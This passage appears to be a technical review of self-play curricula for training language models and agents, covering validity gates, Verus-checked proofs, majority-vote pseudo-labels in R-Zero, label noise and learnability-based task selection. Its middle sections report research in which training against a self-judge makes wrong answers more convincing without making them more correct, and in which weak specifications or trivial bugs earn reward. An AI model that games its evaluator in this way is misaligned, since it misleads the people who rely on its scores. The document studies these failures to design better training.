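Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues tested one that accepted every valid program and let through each invalid one with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward used the proposer's own claimed answers.

At 5% leakage, the gap between reward and true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on the new problems was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

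An average over a wider mixture of tests hid the collapse. At 40% leakage the average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, so comparing the two would have shown no harm. With a strict gate it reached 0.619, so the leak had prevented most of the improvement. The average fell below its starting value only at 70% leakage. A designer who watches the gap between reward and accuracy, and tests the trained skill separately, would notice the problem much sooner.

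The leakage rate is the chance that an invalid task gets in, which is different from the share of invalid tasks in the pool. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposals are invalid and no other filter applies. At a 5% leakage rate, about 48 invalid tasks get in alongside the 50 valid ones, so almost half of the new tasks are invalid.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether a stable model could withstand a late leak by training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowing 5% leakage. The run kept up with the strict one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which the same leak from the start reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the discrepancy, and the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

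Errors seem to do less harm in training on a fixed set of tasks than in self-play. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in which training with a verifier that got up to 15% of labels wrong achieved most of the performance of training with a perfect one. In self-play, a faulty task can also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors can build up. The comparison is loose, however, because the study looked at errors in marking answers rather than errors in choosing which tasks enter training.

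Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool. In the run that used true answers for both roles, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks were arriving, then more slowly until about step 440 as it practised on old ones, and then stopped improving. The researchers attribute the shortage of new tasks to the required difficulty range, not to the validity check. Leakage of up to 20% did not raise the share of proposals admitted, which supports this view. They suggest adding outside tasks or improving the curriculum, since relaxing the gate doesn't help.

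### What formal verification guarantees

Running a program once shows what it does on one input. A task that asks the solver to write a program needs a stronger check, because the program should work on every permitted input. Unit tests can miss errors because they try the program only on selected examples. If the only test for a prime-number checker is that it accepts 3, a program that accepts only 3 will pass.

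*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical proof instead. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust and the steps of a proof that it meets the specification. Verus, an automatic verifier, then checks the proof.

Verus is sound, so any program it accepts meets its specification on all permitted inputs, provided that Verus and the software it relies on work correctly. It is not complete, so it also rejects some correct programs. No general verifier for a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on programs that Verus accepted and did not penalise it for rejected programs, since some of them might have been correct.

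In each round, the solver attempted every specification ten times, and the system labelled each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to its solve rate. The proposer received instructions and examples of all four labels but was not trained. A specification was labelled impossible if all ten attempts failed, so the label could also cover solvable tasks such as F.

The method worked much better than training on the original problems alone. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt, averaged over five random seeds. For Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 translated problems, the solver trained on the same specifications it was tested on but never saw human-written solutions. The other two columns measure transfer to new problems.

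| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the original problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| The same, without checking solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Without Verus to check the solutions, the scores roughly halved, and the proposed tasks no longer gave any clear advantage over the original ones.

Wilf and colleagues also checked that each specification was well formed before the solver attempted it. They did this by attaching a dummy program and telling Verus to accept it without proof. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. Omitting this check more than doubled the computing needed for the solver's attempts but did not lower its scores, because a malformed specification never produces an accepted program and so adds nothing to the training data. In the ungated Python runs, by contrast, faulty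 tasks could still earn a reward.

### Valid tasks that teach little

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may require very little. In one example from *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the program must return the largest number in a list. The output must be at least as large as every number in the list and must appear in the list. If the proposer omits the second condition, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store meets the specification. Verus would accept it, and the solver would learn nothing about searching a list.

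Adding more verified tasks doesn't always help. When Wilf and colleagues increased the number of proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the transfer score on MBPP rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the score on HumanEval barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.3%. Verus checked the tasks equally strictly in both cases, so the extra tasks were probably a better match for MBPP than for HumanEval.

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) adds some protection against empty tasks. Its gate rejects specifications whose conditions on the output appear to require nothing, and a new task can serve as a starting point for later ones only if it differs from earlier tasks and the solver has solved it at least once. *ANCORA* scored 81.5% on Dafny2Verus, 15.8 points above *Propose, Solve, Verify* with a model of the same size. This gain can't be attributed to the gate alone, because Yang also trained the proposer and prepared the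 model differently, and the result comes from a single run. In earlier trials, Yang gave partial rewards for passing some structural checks, such as whether a specification contained the required clauses. This repeatedly made the final model worse, so the finished system uses such checks only to accept or reject tasks.

Checks on software repair tasks have the same limitation. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserts bugs into existing software, and each bug must pass consistency checks before the solver tries to fix it. Given simple instructions, the model still resorted to superficial one-line bugs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues, in *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, point out that unit tests can certify that a repair is correct but not that the bug is realistic.

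Removing apparent flaws from valid tasks doesn't always help either. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some of their programs revealed the answer in variables defined outside the main function. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so they kept them. Deleting comments also hurt performance, perhaps because the comments had provided hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

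## Labelling answers when there is no answer key

A Python interpreter can check a predicted program output, and Verus can check a proof, but neither can check the answer to a new algebra word problem. When a proposer invents thousands of such problems, nobody has solved them in advance, so the usual substitute for an answer key is a pseudo-label, the most common answer among the solver's own attempts.

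Chen and colleagues use votes where checking an answer takes about as much reasoning as finding it, as in arithmetic. For programming, where checking is easier, their proposer writes five unit tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. This raised the score on 123 competition problems from 32% to 39%. But the tests come from the same model as the programs, so they can also be wrong.

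### How a vote can reward a mistake

Suppose the solver attempts a question 20 times. Seven attempts are right, nine make the same mistake, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote makes the shared mistake the label. The true solve rate is 35%, but the system can measure only the agreement rate, which is the fraction of attempts that match the label. That rate is 45%, so the question passes a filter for intermediate difficulty.

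Under GRPO, each of the nine mistaken attempts then gets an advantage of +1.11. Every other attempt, including the seven correct ones, gets −0.90. Training makes the mistake more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of answer "false-popular" and warn that self-correction becomes even harder once it dominates.

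Taking more attempts makes this worse. If the percentages above are the solver's long-run rates, the mistake wins a vote of ten attempts about 57% of the time and the right answer wins about 30% of the time. The rest are ties. In a vote of 100 attempts, the mistake wins about 86% of the time.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. First, a small sample of attempts may not show which answer the solver gives most often. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that this risk shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Second, the most common answer may be wrong, and more attempts cannot fix this or, in general, reveal it. Their training method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by making more cautious updates on questions where the votes are scattered.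 It matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Ordinary GRPO has no such safeguard. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that an answer matching the label gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the agreement rate. The advantage is 1.53 when three attempts in ten agree and 0.65 when seven do. Because fewer answers match in the first case, the total advantage of the matching answers is the same in both, and a doubtful label affects training as much as a well-supported one. The proposed remedy is to give no positive label unless one answer is well ahead of the others.

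### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built an entire mathematics curriculum on pseudo-labels. Their system, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts with two copies of one language model and trains them separately as proposer and solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the agreement rate, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch.
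2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the vote.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 for any other answer.

A question with an agreement rate of 0.45 earns the proposer 0.9 out of 1 before the penalty. With ten attempts, the question in the example above would pass the filter more than 96% of the time.

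To find out how often the labels were right, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. In a separate check that also covered the fourth round, they used Google's Gemini. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.58 on seven mathematics tests before training.

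| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) | Score, one shared model | Correct labels, shared model (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not measured | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The score peaked at 49.07 in the third round and dropped to 46.52 in the fourth, still well above where it started. Smaller models peaked sooner. One with 1.7 billion parameters levelled off at about 39.2 in the first two rounds, and one with 0.6 billion peaked at 27.39 in the first round.

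The two graders disagree by 14 points about the third round, so the true label accuracy is uncertain. The decline is clearer, because both graders found lower accuracy in every successive round and the fall from 79% to 63% is too large to be sampling error. The questions also became harder. The first-round solver scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions.

Huang and colleagues doubt that faulty labels are the main cause of the drop in scores. In the first round, about 71% of labels were correct for all three model sizes, yet the smallest model got worse from then on, while the largest kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. The researchers suggest that training on self-generated data may also reduce the variety of the model's output or amplify its biases. However, small models may tolerate less label noise, which would also fit these figures.

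Sharing one model between the two roles lowered both the scores and the label accuracy in every round, and the scores declined from the second round onwards. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Their other ablation removed one safeguard at a time from the two-model system:

| Version of R-Zero, 4B model | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
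|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| Without the 3-to-7 filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
| Before training | 42.58 | 26.34 |

Removing the repetition penalty lowered mathematics performance most. Without the filter, the model kept much of its gain in mathematics but almost none in general reasoning. The filter both sets the difficulty and removes questions with unreliable labels, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

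R-Zero also worked as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. Training the 4B model on those problems alone gave a score of 48.99, and two rounds of R-Zero beforehand raised this to 51.34. A third round lowered it to 49.62, even though the score from R-Zero alone was still rising.

### Why harder questions have worse labels

R-Zero rewards its proposer most when half of the solver's answers agree. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep agreement that low, and majority votes on harder questions are more often wrong. Liao and colleagues found that the share of wrong majorities on existing mathematics tests rose sharply with difficulty. In R-Zero, majority votes were still more accurate than single attempts. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round and 63% in the third, while no version of the solver scored above 61% on the first round's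 questions or 50.5% on the third's.

A task the solver never solves, such as F in the running example, has no effect on training with a real verifier, but with pseudo-labels chosen by vote, some wrong answer becomes the label and training reinforces it. The impossible task B can cause the same harm, because four of ten attempts at a question with no answer may still give the same answer.

A low agreement rate is hard to interpret. The question may be difficult, so that attempts go wrong in different ways. It may be ambiguous, so that attempts split between several reasonable readings, or ill-posed, with no correct answer. Early in training, the proposer built by Chen and colleagues wrote sums such as 563 + 247 − 189. After 20 steps it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The decimals never end, so two solvers could both calculate it correctly and still disagree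 because they rounded differently.

Huang and colleagues use the lower limit of their filter as a rough quality check, because very low agreement often indicates a flawed question or an unreliable label. This limit also excludes sound but hard questions. The upper limit discards questions with eight or more matching answers because the solver has little left to learn from them, even though their labels are the most likely to be right.

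Other systems that generate their own questions show the same decline. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), people verified the answers to 200 generated questions. When the proposer chose its questions freely, the accuracy of the votes fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Giving the system a memory of the solver's past errors raised the fifth-round figure to 72%, and test scores then peaked in the fifth round instead of the third. In *AERO* (2026), only 35% of majority votes were correct by the fifth round. Having the model correct its own answers independently produced more accurate labels, but their accuracy also declined.

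Label accuracy can rise when the questions stay the same. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) trained models on a fixed pool of unlabelled questions, starting with the easy ones, and the labels across the pool became more accurate over three rounds. The solver improved while the questions got no harder, whereas R-Zero's proposer kept making questions harder as its solver improved.

### Letting a model judge its own answers

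Instead of taking a vote, a system can show a model one answer and ask whether it is correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested using this judgment as the reward. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics question and judged each answer without seeing the solution. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning, and used the real answers only to audit the results.

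After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of test answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not drift away from actual accuracy, which rose slightly, so the inflation came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward and not from the training method. When Google's Gemma model was both solver and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

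Using other judges didn't solve the problem. A judge more than three times the size accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted at least 55% of them, even though all three had to agree. When the panel's verdict became the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. According to Zhou, judges that assess only the finished answer all respond to how plausible it looks, so they all accept more errors when training makes those errors more plausible.

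The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy has a simple upper limit:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. In the main experiment this limit was 0.79, and the measured gap reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was 0.09. Self-made curricula are exposed to this problem by design, because they favour questions that the solver often gets wrong. At a solve rate of 0.3, the gap could be as large as 0.7.

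The proposed fix is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. In a test on 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the other answer did equally well. When its verdict was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the solver's accuracy did not improve.

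This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Here the judge could reason at length and solved 93% of the questions, far more than the hampered solver. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with hidden unit tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. At the edge of the solver's ability, a judge of equal strength makes the same mistakes. In the earlier example, it would accept the popular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer only 35%.

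Evidence from outside the solver can help correct labels that its own votes get wrong. Liao and colleagues had a model turn each attempt into a short Python program, ran it, and gave extra votes to attempts whose answers matched the output. In the example, if all seven correct attempts passed this check and none of the mistaken ones did, giving each verified attempt 1.3 votes would change the label. The method raised a small mathematics model's score on a hard competition test from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%, but the gain on an easier test was only 1.6 points. It depends on an accurate translation into code, because a program that repeats the solver's misreading of the question will confirm the wrong answer.

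### Label noise on fixed tasks and in a live loop

Several studies from 2026 found that models trained on a fixed set of questions can learn even when many of the labels are wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on 374 programming problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score was within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

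Much of this tolerance follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. Reversing every result in a group changes each advantage from A to −A. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q)A, so when q is 20% it keeps the right sign and 60% of its original size. However, Plesner and colleagues chose the errors afresh each time the model saw a problem, whereas a mistaken vote tends to recur because it reflects the solver's systematic errors.

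Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, came closer to this situation by replacing correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, which featured heavily in their earlier training. At 50%, performance fell for Qwen models on graph puzzles and for Llama models on mathematics and science.

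Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute claims that models learn well even when every label is wrong. They rechecked a dataset behind these claims and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong labels were right. After they removed those labels, training on the rest gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data and did no better than rewarding correct formatting. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, starting with a 1.5% loss when a tenth were wrong.

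Training may tolerate wrong labels because errors on different questions cancel out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how each answer would change the model. In a typical batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the rest came from other questions. Correct labels pushed the model in a shared direction, while wrong majority-vote labels pushed it in unrelated directions.

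One experiment corrupted correct labels in two ways and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the similarity at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and when the rule reversed 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. The relationship between errors can therefore matter more than their number.

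Even so, true labels produced a better model. After 20 training steps, the model's majority-vote accuracy on a mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with pseudo-labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but they did not study longer runs. In longer runs by Rahman and colleagues, rewards based entirely on majority votes helped only models specialised in mathematics. One general model improved at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer. The questions were fixed in that experiment, so the solver's feedback on itself was enough to cause the collapse.

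A live loop adds a second source of feedback, because the proposer's reward depends on the same votes. Questions that split the solver between a right answer and a popular mistake score well, so the proposer learns to write more of them. If it keeps returning to one kind of question, the mistakes are likely to be similar. Still, the leak experiment by Pu and colleagues showed that a loop can survive a lot of noise for a time. R-Zero's best 4B model came from a round in which, according to Gemini, about half the labels were wrong. Wilson and colleagues recommend labelling with the current solver and drawing fresh, varied questions, which they consider as important as making errors rare.

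## Selecting tasks of intermediate difficulty

A task can be solvable, valid and correctly labelled but still too easy or too hard for the solver to learn from. Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which is usually unknown, so many systems instead look for tasks that the current solver solves only some of the time.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa and colleagues define a goal as having intermediate difficulty if the current solver's chance of reaching it lies between two limits, which they set at 0.1 and 0.9. The lower limit makes sure that training has some successes to reinforce. The upper limit stops the system from returning to a small set of goals that the solver has already mastered. Results were much the same with any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1.

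Few goals fall inside the band, so the researchers trained a pair of neural networks to find them. The generator turned random numbers into goals, and the discriminator learned to tell whether a goal was inside the band. The generator learned to produce goals that the discriminator would classify as inside it. After each round, the system labelled the goals it had just used by their success rate and updated both networks. A third of the goals in each round came from earlier rounds, so that the solver would not forget them.

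When a simulated four-legged robot learned to move around a U-shaped maze this way, only about 20% of its goals were inside the band at any time. It still learned faster than with goals drawn at random, most of which it could not reach. The researchers also tried drawing goals at random, testing each one and keeping only those in the band. This took far more computation and did only slightly better, so a curriculum can apparently work well even if most of its tasks are outside the band.

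### Three ways to derive learnability

A band treats a solve rate of 0.15 and one of 0.5 as equally good. To rank the tasks inside it, a designer needs a score, and the usual choice is learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

It is 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time.

The simplest derivation multiplies p, the probability that an attempt produces a success to learn from, by 1 − p, the amount the solve rate can still rise. For maze D in the running example, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

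Learnability is also the variance of the solver's result when success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The average result is then p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it, so the average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). A high score therefore means that the solver's results are inconsistent.

The third derivation is based on the size of the training signal. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) analyses a solver that makes a single choice between a right and a wrong action. Under the paper's simple learning rule, a success makes the chosen action more probable and a failure changes nothing. A success happens with probability p and shifts the solver's preferences by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a solver that already favours the right action has little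 left to change. The expected progress per attempt is 2ηp(1 − p), where η is the learning rate.

Group-based training gives a similar result. For a task with solve rate p, the average absolute advantage of an answer in GRPO is 2p(1 − p) before dividing by the standard deviation and 2√(p(1 − p)), a flatter curve, afterward. The division raises the signal from a task with a solve rate of 0.1 from 36% to 60% of the signal from a task with a rate of 0.5.

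### ProCuRL and the best achievable rate

Tzannetos and colleagues began with a more general score, p(p* − p), where p* is the best achievable solve rate. The coin toss C scores zero under this version, since p and p* are both 0.5. But p* is usually unknown, so their method, ProCuRL, sets it to 1 for every task, which turns the score into p(1 − p). They acknowledge that this can lead to poor choices, for example if every task has a best achievable rate below 0.5.

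Their theorem also applies to fewer cases than the method does. It shows that expected progress is proportional to p(1 − p/p*), which ranks tasks in the same order as p(p* − p) only if they all have the same best achievable rate, p*. It also assumes that practising one task has no effect on any other, although a curriculum is useful mainly because practice on some tasks helps with others.

The experiments support using both factors. In one environment, the solver steered a point through a gate to a goal. In the other, BasicKarel, it used simple commands to turn one grid into another. The table shows average success on the training tasks after a million training steps. For the first environment, it also shows the total number of steps, including those used to measure solve rates.

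| How tasks were chosen | Point and gate | BasicKarel | Total steps, point and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), with p measured | 0.84 | 0.76 | 17.4 million |
| p(1 − p), with p predicted | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 million |
| p alone, favouring easy tasks | 0.50 | 0.11 | 17.1 million |
| 1 − p alone, favouring hard tasks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 37 million |
| At random | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 million |

Choosing tasks by 1 − p alone, which is the minimax reward, left the solver with almost no successes. Choosing by p alone worked moderately well in the first environment, which has many easy tasks, but was much worse than choosing at random in the second.

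### Two common estimates of regret

Most research on generating mazes and similar environments kept regret as its target and estimated it from the solver's own record. The best-known method is Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which generates random levels, scores them, stores the high-scoring ones in a buffer and trains the solver on them again. A variant called ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels.

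Both of the usual scores depend on the solver's value function, V, which predicts at every step how much reward is still to come. Positive value loss measures how far events turn out better than predicted. The error at one step is:

error = reward + γ × V(next step) − V(this step)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, set slightly below 1. For each step, the method adds up the errors from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight. It then replaces negative totals with zero and averages the totals over the whole attempt.

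Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the solver's best result so far:

score = average over all steps of (R_max − V)

R_max is the highest return the solver has ever achieved on that level.

Both scores can be positive when true regret is zero. Suppose a solver has mastered a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal, but it sees only the nearby cells and predicts an average return of 0.6. Its true regret is zero, yet maximum Monte Carlo gives the maze a score of 0.4. Positive value loss is also above zero, because each success returns more than the solver predicted. Maze F is solvable, but the solver has never solved it. Its true regret on F is 1, but R_max is 0, so maximum Monte Carlo can't give F a positive score unless the solver predicts a negative return.

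### What these estimates select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how the two estimates behave in practice in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates with a laser distance sensor. They used their best solver from PLR with maximum Monte Carlo to collect 2,500 levels, spread evenly over solve rates from 0 to 1, and scored them all.

Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the solve rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that mastered levels ranked alongside levels solved half the time. The researchers suspect the value function is the cause, since a robot with a limited view can't predict well how an attempt will end.

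Slight correlations would be thin evidence on their own. The contents of the buffers, averaged over training, are more convincing:

| Levels | Average solve rate | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 0.69 | 0.01 |
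| Levels selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Solvers trained by PLR and ACCEL mostly repeated levels they had already mastered. The levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than the random levels in the fifth row, although a different solver attempted the random ones.

### Sampling for Learnability

The replacement proposed by Rutherford and colleagues, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does without a regret estimate. With a single robot in JaxNav, it repeats three steps:

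1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current solver on each for 2,000 time steps.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for every level and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
3. Train the solver for 50 updates on levels drawn from those 100.

In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, half of the training levels were still random.

The researchers wanted a harder test than average success on a few hand-designed mazes. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels and had each trained solver attempt every level ten times. They then selected the levels on which that solver had done worst, such as the bottom 1%, and ran it on them again. They did this because some levels reach the bottom group through bad luck, so the first results would make the solver look worse than it is.

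With one robot, the methods had similar success rates over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. With four robots sharing the space, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels, while SFL beat them all. In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, and SFL led only on the worst-case test. SFL also beat PLR and random selection in XLand-Minigrid, where each task combines different rules and goals.

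PLR and ACCEL improved when their score was learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and SFL got worse when its score was positive value loss. The choice of score therefore accounts for much of the difference in performance between the methods.

The results are not evidence against regret itself. In the single-robot test, the researchers also ran SFL with 1 − p as the score and only solvable levels to choose from, which approximates true regret. This version performed as well as ordinary SFL. When levels were not guaranteed to be solvable, it performed poorly because it favoured impossible ones.

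Rutherford and colleagues then asked whether the exact shape of the score matters or whether it is enough to exclude levels with a solve rate of 0 or 1. Giving every other level the same score still beat all the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, but by a smaller margin than p(1 − p) did. They conclude that SFL's gains don't come mainly from excluding those levels. Moving the score's peak from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best result in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 did badly. A score of 1 − p that dropped to zero for unsolved levels did as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

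SFL assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails and that the environment is deterministic. It also depends on a random generator producing useful levels often enough for SFL to find them.

### Alternatives to p(1 − p)

The PAIRED theorem describes the solver if training reaches an equilibrium, but doesn't show that training will reach one. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with a method called NCC, which assigns a probability to each level in a buffer and gradually raises the probabilities of high-scoring levels. An entropy term keeps the probability from concentrating on one level. The paper proves that, with regret as the score, training reaches a point where small changes to the solver bring almost no further improvement against an adversary that chooses levels this way.

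The proof requires the proposer and the solver to have exactly opposite interests. They do when the proposer's reward is regret, because whatever the solver gains, the proposer loses. Using learnability as the reward breaks this condition, because when a solver's success rate on a task rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the task's learnability also rises. The proof also assumes a fixed set of levels and a simpler training rule than the one in the experiments.

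In Minigrid, where Monette and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, NCC with true regret was by far the most reliable on worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. Learnability therefore looks like a good substitute when regret can't be calculated, but not a general improvement on it.

They also extended learnability to tasks with graded scores. Since p(1 − p) is a variance, they started from the standard deviation of the solver's returns on each level. In several environments this was also large on levels where the solver did very badly, so they multiplied it by a bell curve centred on the average return across the buffer, which lowers the score of levels far from that average. In Craftax, a complex survival game, this score beat PLR whether they used it in NCC or in SFL.

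Solve rates also leave out what happened during an attempt, as Mead and colleagues point out in their January 2026 work on DEGen. Their regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, uses the solver's predictions throughout an attempt, though it too gives zero to levels the solver has never solved. It improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes that could require a key, PLR did extremely poorly with the two older estimates and much better with the new one, while SFL also did poorly. Two mazes that are each solved half the time have the same learnability even if only one requires the key, although mazes requiring the key are much rarer and the solver learns more from them.

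*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps positive value loss and adds two terms. One is the error of a model that learns to predict what the solver will observe next, and the other estimates how much practising a level reduces the difficulty of other levels. After 10,000 updates each, TRACED's solvers had an average solve rate on new mazes that was 22% higher, in relative terms, than that of ACCEL's solvers, though training took 6% longer. A weakness of the prediction error is that it also stays high wherever events are random.

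### How three rewards score the six tasks

The language-model systems turn similar scores into rewards for a trained proposer. Huang and colleagues use 1 − 2|p − ½| in R-Zero, with the agreement rate standing in for p. Zhao and colleagues use 1 − p in Absolute Zero, or zero if p is 0 or 1. Here is how these rewards treat the six example tasks and one extra task, guessing a random digit, if the system knows the true solve rate:

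| Task | p | Learnability, p(1 − p) | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | ProCuRL's original p(p* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D, learnable maze | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| E, copy of D | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| F, solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a digit | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

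The first two rewards depend only on how far the solve rate p is from one half, so they always rank tasks in the same order. Both rank the coin toss first, even though its solve rate can't rise above 0.5. SFL keeps only the top-ranked levels, so it would select the same ones under either reward. The two differ as rewards for a trained proposer, because maze D earns 84% of the maximum under learnability and only 60% under R-Zero's reward.

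Absolute Zero's reward is higher for the maze than for the coin, but it is higher still for the digit guess, at 0.9. The formula gives the most reward to the hardest task that the solver ever solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The small number of attempts brings the reward closer to their description. With eight attempts, the solver fails the digit guess every time in 43% of cases, and the reward is then zero. This lowers the average reward for the digit guess to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the coin and 0.64 for the maze. The average is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26, so the guessing game with the highest average reward has roughly four equally likely answers. Its average would be 0.65, slightly more than the maze's.

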